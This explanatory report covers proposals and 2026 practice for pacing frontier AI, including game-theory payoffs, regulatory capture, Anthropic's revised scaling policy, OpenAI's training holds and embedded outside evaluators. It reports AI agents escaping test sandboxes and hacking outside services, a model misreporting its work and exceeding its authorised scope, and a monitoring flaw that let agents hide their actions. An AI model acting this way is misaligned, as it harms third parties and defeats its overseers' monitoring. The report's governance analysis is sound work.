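# Voluntary and government-mandated pacing of frontier AI: designs and the risk of regulatory capture

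## What pacing means and why rival labs find it hard to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. It applies to frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A pacing rule limits how fast these companies train stronger models, use them internally or release them to customers, but it does not stop development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes pacing as giving companies "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" (to align a model is to make its aims match what its developers intend), with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says he does not mean a halt to training. A temporary stop, such as a hold on one model until it passes a safety test, still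 counts as pacing because it lowers the average speed.

Calls to slow AI go back at least to a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their failures. Two things changed his mind in 2026. AI models had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had told them to. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

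### What a pacing rule can limit

A limit on training, internal use or release can leave the other two unrestricted. A release gate, for example, is a condition that a model must meet before customers get it. A lab that may not sell its new model can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A gate on release alone would not restrict this use of models, and it would keep everyone outside the company from seeing the new model.

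Older proposals paid little attention to internal use. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) list four things a lab should suspend when a model turns out to be dangerous: its development, its deployment, customers' access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. They do not list internal use separately because they thought most ways for a model to cause harm required public release. That was a reasonable assumption about the models of 2023, but it has held up less well than the rest of their scheme. They did recognize that if a pause restricts only the size of training runs, labs can use the time to improve their algorithms and then jump ahead when the restriction ends.

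The words "voluntary" and "mandated" also combine two separate questions, who sets the rule and who can punish a breach. When a company publishes its own limit, it sets the rule, and the only punishment for a breach is whatever embarrassment the press and its own staff can cause. When rivals sign a contract, they set the rule together, and an arbitrator or a court can award damages. Under a statute, the legislature sets the rule and a regulator fines offenders. Mixtures are common. A law can require a company to write its own safety plan and then fine it for departing from that plan. A government can also request a delay without a statute and still have ways to penalize a refusal. Knowing who can punish a breach is usually more helpful for predicting whether a limit will hold than knowing who wrote the rule.

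### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

On July 28, 2026, lab employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller labs. The count soon passed 1,200, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

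The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories did not ask the government to slow anything down yet, and their request proposes neither a speed limit nor a body to decide on one. Axios described the petition as a call for an international framework capable of throttling AI development, which goes a step further than the petition's wording.

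The signatories also wrote that they were turning to the government because no single lab could realistically slow down on its own under "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking ranks whatever the other does, but both do better if neither breaks ranks than if both do. Suppose there are only two labs, and each chooses to pace or to race. The payoffs below are invented. They represent everything a lab cares about, including revenue, standing and its own exposure to a disaster, and lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

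| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A paces** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **Lab A races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B paces, A gets 8 by pacing and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 4 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each when they could have had 8 each by pacing. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless and both sincerely prefer the outcome where both pace.

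A penalty for racing can make joint pacing stable. A lab that races while the other paces gains 2 (10 instead of 8), so the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, must be above 2. With a fine of 5 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2.5. Racing is then worth 7.5 against 8 for pacing, and the pact holds. With the same fine and a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.5, racing is worth 8.5, and the pact fails. The break-even chance of detection for a fine of 5 is 40%.

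Even when a pacing pact is stable, mutual racing can be stable too. Suppose the expected penalty is 2.5 and A believes that B will race. A then gets 1 from pacing and 1.5 from racing (4 minus the penalty), so it does better by racing. At these numbers, a lab should pace only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace. For pacing to be the better choice regardless of what the rival does, the expected penalty has to exceed 3, which with a fine of 5 requires a detection rate above 60%. The penalty needed to sustain the pact also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If automated AI research raised that payoff from 10 to 20, the penalty needed would rise from 2 to more than 12.

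Real labs meet again and again, and this repetition can sometimes replace the fine. If B responds to a breach by racing forever after, A gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later round, so A does at least as well by keeping the pact if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat only works if B notices the breach and if racing in response can still hurt A by then. Recursive self-improvement makes the second condition doubtful, because a lab that gets far enough ahead may have nothing to fear from a rival that starts late.

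The dilemma also depends on how dangerous the labs believe racing is. A lab that expects to suffer badly if it races alone would put that payoff at, say, 7 rather than 10, and would then pace without any fine as long as its rival did. Some of the disagreement between labs about slowing down is therefore disagreement about the payoffs. The table also leaves out other developers, and a pact between A and B is worth less to both of them if a third developer, C, is racing. Chinese developers were the usual example in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett judged the worry that they would catch up during a pause to be overblown, partly because those firms were behind and short of advanced chips. By July 2026, Axios was reporting that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights were closing the gap.

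### The same numbers describe a cartel

The same payoffs could describe two cement makers who agree to limit output to keep the price up. If both keep the agreement, they earn 8 each. If both flood the market, they earn 4 each. If only one secretly sells more, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. The argument about the labs applies here too, including the penalty of 2 needed to sustain the agreement. Nobody could tell from the payoffs alone whether they described a safety pact or collusion, meaning an agreement among competitors to limit competition.

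The difference is in the effect on people the table leaves out. Builders pay more and get nothing in return when cement makers hold back output. When labs hold back a dangerous model, the public faces less risk, but customers wait longer for a better product and may pay more for the old one. A pacing agreement can easily have both effects, which is why competition law is relevant to any pact between rival labs. To judge such a pact, an outsider has to find out how much danger the delay removes and whether a narrower restriction would have removed as much.

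Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. Unlike collusion, with which it is often confused, it requires a public authority as well as the firms. The classic account is by the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that only the state has the power to coerce, and that firms will try to use that power to get four things: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

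Established firms often value control of entry more than cash, because any subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers to start up since its creation in 1938. He also described how Texas and Louisiana limited trucks in the early 1930s. A truck that served one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000.

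Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, a chapter on the article and its influence, think Stigler's general claim overstates the power of business. Within a few years of the article's publication, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry had fought. Stigler's statistics on truck weights can also be explained without industry influence, since sparsely populated states have long rail hauls and less reason to fear heavy trucks. Most relevant here, he assumed, but did not show, that the industry's interest conflicted with the public's, though a rule can serve both.

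This case interested Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors one day a week. The two groups did not have to coordinate, and the bootleggers profited however sincere the Baptists were. In AI, a single company can play both parts, so arguing about its motives is rather unproductive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing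 to go public, and that this would matter even if his concern were genuine.

A single rule can also involve both capture and collusion. Cartels are weak because their members cannot sue one another for cheating, but the state can punish cheaters. Stigler noted that even industries that already control entry often want a body with coercive powers to administer their prices. Labs that ask for a law to enforce a safety pact are asking for the same kind of help. Whether the result is capture depends on details such as who is exempt, whether a newcomer could afford to comply, and who decides when the restriction ends. Capture can also make regulation lax, when firms lobby for a weak rule or a regulator does not enforce it.

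### Four ways to organise a pause

Alaga and Schuett's paper is a useful introduction to the options because it describes four versions of one scheme that share the same trigger and differ only in who is in charge. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are notified and pause their own similar work. The model's developer then contains it, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

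| Version | Who checks and enforces | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that they all hire | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator that can levy fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

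The expected penalty rises as you move down the table, but each version can fail in a different way. Under voluntary pausing, the penalty is damage to a lab's reputation, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions. A pausing agreement adds a contractual fine, but a lab can decide to pay it and carry on, so they suggest tying the fine to revenue. They also doubt that labs would sign. For the near term, they prefer a mutual auditor because it has access to every participant's models and applies the same tests to all of them. However, it also gives a great deal of power to one organisation, whose judgement could cost a developer billions of dollars. Legal duties should produce the most compliance and are the only version in which an elected government has a say. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, but they warn that legislation is slow, that firms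 may lobby to weaken it and that regulators may be lenient with the industry.

They acknowledge that labs could misuse a pause. A leading lab could trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and where there are several auditors, a lab that has fallen behind might want to trigger one to catch up. They propose openness about the tests and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that such manipulation would require several teams to keep quiet. This is plausible but untested, like most of the paper, and they say they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

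Amodei's plan of September 2026 draws on several of these versions. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can report incidents and check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

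The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that, because passing laws takes time, companies should work together on voluntary standards without waiting for legislation. In the two-lab example, embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection but do not change the fine. If the fine is zero, a lab that cheats has only its reputation to lose, even if it is certain to be caught.

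## Limits a lab sets for itself: Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's halted training

A lab that limits itself writes the rule, judges whether it has kept the rule, and can change the rule when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, and withdrew that promise in February 2026. OpenAI stopped parts of its training in the summer of 2026 and again in September, after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and it withheld a model it had planned to release in October.

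### The if-then policy of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, then Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and numbered them. It spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

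The pause followed from this structure. A lab that cannot put the required safeguards in place has to stay below the capability threshold that triggers them, and the sure way to do that is to stop training stronger models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. The commitment covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

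Suppose a lab expects its next model to cross the biology threshold in March, but its safeguards won't be ready until June. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training pauses for three months. If the safeguards are ready in February, training continues without a pause. A lab can therefore avoid delays by spending on safety early, which is roughly what Anthropic meant when it called the policy an internal "forcing function".

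Anthropic says this worked for ASL-3. To meet that standard, it developed better classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and judged the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and GovAI regards such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

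The thresholds caused more trouble because Anthropic could not always tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the work finished. Anthropic cautiously applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, but the same uncertainty left it with a weak case when it asked governments and other labs to act.

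### How version 3.0 removed the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no equivalent of the old sentence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarizes the four thresholds. SL4 is the second-highest level on the research institute RAND's scale of model-weight security.

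| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
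| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument, but valid against well-resourced attackers; security at roughly SL4 |
| Opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
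| AI research fast enough to fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports | The same argument about misuse, valid against top-tier states and the company's own chief executive, plus one that the models lack dangerous goals |

Neither column contains an explicit duty to stop. Anthropic's firmest commitments are to measures it already knows how to carry out. It expects to meet its own recommendations for the first and third thresholds, but says it cannot guarantee safety on its own for the last.

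Anthropic's main reason for the change is a version of the two-lab problem in which the public also loses. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, the careful one can no longer do useful safety research, and the world may end up less safe. This is a stronger claim than that a lone pause hurts the lab. It can be true only if the models that fill the gap are more dangerous than the ones the pausing lab would have built, and if safety research on older models teaches much less than research on new ones. It would be false if a public halt by a leading lab pushed its rivals or a government to act, which is close to what Anthropic had hoped for in 2023. Anthropic withdrew the pledge based on a forecast, since it concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

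Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the higher safety levels alone. RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when a target is their top priority, and RAND judged it "currently not possible". Critics of the rewrite find this argument strange, because the pause clause was written for exactly the case in which a lab could not yet build the safeguards. Anthropic's answer therefore has to rest on its first argument, that a lab does no good by pausing alone. The company considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. Retreating openly was at least easier to notice than weakening the definitions would have been.

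Anthropic also gave political reasons, writing that governments had moved slowly and had come to favor competitiveness over safety. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" as well in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with two publishing requirements. It must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside experts review these reports under certain conditions, which Anthropic's models did not yet meet in February.

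Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, and the version of July 8, 2026 was the fifth in under five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, the two areas where the recommendations are most demanding. A revised threshold may be a better one, and Anthropic posts marked-up copies of most revisions so outsiders can compare the wording, but a threshold is only useful as a tripwire if it stays in place while the models approach it.

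### Critics, and Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz collected the early reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He also reported a worry that if Anthropic could not make such a commitment, other labs had little reason to try.

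Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode returned to the subject in the autumn with a list of Anthropic decisions that he thought conflicted with its stated mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list. It includes version 3.0 itself and the complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which according to Calvin has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. The second complaint matters because California's SB 53 obliges developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for departing from it. Anthropic meets that duty with the compliance framework, so the RSP remains a promise that no regulator enforces. Anthropic's stated reason for separate documents is that it wants the RSP to stay focused on the most severe risks. Still, the threat of fines gives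 a company a reason to keep its more ambitious rules out of the document the state can enforce.

Amodei replied to Calvin with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, aggressive filtering of biology questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a clash with the US defense department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but not that it can bind itself in advance, which was the point of the 2023 pledge.

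In November Amodei made a new promise of sorts. He repeated that he believes AI can be built safely, then added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the 2023 pledge, this promise has no threshold, no list of safeguards and no test that an outsider could run. It depends on Anthropic's leaders coming to believe that AI can't be built safely, while they run a company whose revenue depends on the belief that it can.

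### Two clauses about competitors

Since its April 2025 revision, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

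An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to staying in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Anthropic therefore follows its own plan by default and moves to the higher standard if its rivals cooperate, whereas OpenAI starts from the higher standard and may lower it if a rival defects.

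The two clauses would have similar effects if every lab could see what the others were doing, but they differ when a lab lacks that information. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it has evidence that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic need not add its extra safeguards until it has evidence that its rivals are careful. On paper, OpenAI's clause is the better default. Even after relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must remain "more protective than the worst competitor", but that can mean very little if the worst competitor does nothing. Under both clauses, the lab itself decides whether the condition has been met.

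OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced its decisions of August and September 2026. In that period it was adding restrictions.

### OpenAI's holds, July to November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test left their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal research prototype that took part, and no model awaiting release was involved.

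OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then cleared the remaining jobs one at a time. The company described these steps and the larger holds that followed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026).

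For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, had very strong hacking skills. It used the time to harden its research systems, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not publish a test that it had to pass before restarting. It announced the pause only after the two weeks were over, so nobody outside could have used the announcement to check whether training had really stopped.

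On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting on August 18. This hold had the clearest restart condition of the series, because each job could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the new standard, with safety research going first.

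OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. It first wanted smaller experiments to provide more evidence of alignment and to show that the new safeguards worked. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI said that it had restarted the run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, and that some smaller experiments remained on hold. The same post confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The hold therefore delayed Astra's successors. OpenAI released Astra itself on September 3, six days after the restart, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

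The evidence for release included a test with decoys. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

**The September pause.** About three weeks after the restart, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents attack the rebuilt defenses. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed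 the flaws they had found. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This leaves open the possibility of routes that are difficult to exploit or visible to the monitors. The company has since trained its frontier models without live internet access.

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found problems with the model. *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (Gizchina, 2026) says OpenAI had expected to launch it in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users, according to *OpenAI Unveils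 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra's respect for its authorized scope as a major reason to release that model.

OpenAI never lifted the hold on GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the newer Astra outperforms the September version at less than a third of the cost on one test of agents, and is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for the ability to speed up AI development. Customers thus waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

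OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The August and September posts do not specify which of these bodies, if either, ordered a hold or approved a restart. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it was judging its readiness by a standard it had already decided to replace.

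OpenAI engaged two outside organizations that evaluate AI systems for dangerous behavior, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the agents had done in July. On October 22 the two reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pilot review came too early to show whether the October 1 restart was justified.

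### What a promise its maker can rewrite can still achieve

In mid-August, Anthropic, which had once promised to pause, said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Meanwhile, OpenAI was describing the training it had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal. A written pledge would have been a poor guide to which company would stop. OpenAI stopped because it had just had a serious incident and had a list of things to repair.

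Whether a lab will stop voluntarily depends heavily on how long the repair takes. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American labs, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, which covers Anthropic's own training delay that November. A lab can tolerate a stop that is short compared with its lead, and will probably accept one if it knows what it has to fix. The 2023 pledge could have required a stop of unknown length while researchers worked on a problem nobody knew how to solve. Voluntary limits look much weaker in that situation, and Anthropic gave up its limit before reaching it.

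A short pause can still lead to lasting rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity. This small pause rule has a trigger and a deadline, which is more than OpenAI published for its two-week pause.

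Nonbinding public goals can also move work along. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to do the same. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports that it met the goal on October 6. Anthropic graded this result itself, but it had published the goal and the assessment method in advance, so a failure would have been hard to hide.

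The published text also lets critics hold a company to its commitments. Calvin could point to a specific commitment that had disappeared. Nobody could do the same for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had never said publicly how reliably a model must stay within its authorization before release. This gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, since those are less embarrassing to break.

On December 1, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had paused, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. OpenAI now wants common standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Its competitor clause and Anthropic's both depend on what rivals are doing, and neither lab has a reliable way to find out.

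## Outside evaluators with staff-like access to the labs

A lab can see what its rivals release, but not what they train or how they use unreleased models. Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would fill that gap. He calls this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and wants the evaluators to help assess training methods as well as finished models.

### What an evaluator has to see

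An outside tester usually receives a finished model and sends it prompts. This can show whether the model is good at hacking, but not whether the lab stopped training when it claimed to or used an unreleased model to build the next one. To confirm OpenAI's two-week pause in August, for example, an evaluator would have needed records of which training jobs ran on the company's computers and an employee willing to explain what each job was for.

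Finding a breach also does nothing unless the evaluator reports it. In the two-lab example, a pact with a fine of 5 needed a detection rate above 40%. Suppose an evaluator with excellent access notices 80% of breaches but reports only half of those because it fears losing the contract. The effective detection rate is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, just short of what the pact needs. Getting the evaluator to report every breach it notices would raise the rate to 80%, while perfect access would raise it only to 50%.

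Earlier arrangements were weak on both counts. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a model evaluator, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. ARC wrote at the time that it could not reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training). *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, quotes METR describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have them.

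The terms still bound companies only loosely in early 2026. Any company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason, including disliking where the review was heading. Companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR noted the cuts only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note, so readers cannot tell how much a company removed.

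### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organizations' systems. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement, under which a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what it had to remove.

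METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | Its findings, without approval but subject to redactions it can challenge | |
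| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees | As at the middle level | METR |

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. The limit on architecture is the most awkward, since a change in it could make a model more capable or harder to monitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

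The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems. It believes they saw nothing sensitive. Still, giving an outsider staff-like access creates another way for attackers to get into a lab. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a possible compromise proposed by Carly Tryens, who writes for the auditing institute AVERI. She favors secure enclaves, protected computing environments where auditors can examine sensitive material without the company having to hand over everything.

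METR's *Updates* list includes reviews, dated October 20 and November 5, of the sections of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on the risks from automated research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. A limit on the speed of AI progress would need this kind of measurement, and a lab that measures its own progress has an interest in the result.

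Still, METR can only tell the public what it finds. It can't halt a training run or make Anthropic fix anything.

### OpenAI's shorter and narrower version

Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, whose signatories pledged to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. This is a much smaller promise, because an independent external auditor need not work inside the lab.

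On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have only preliminarily agreed on a broader test of the monitoring systems.
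- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

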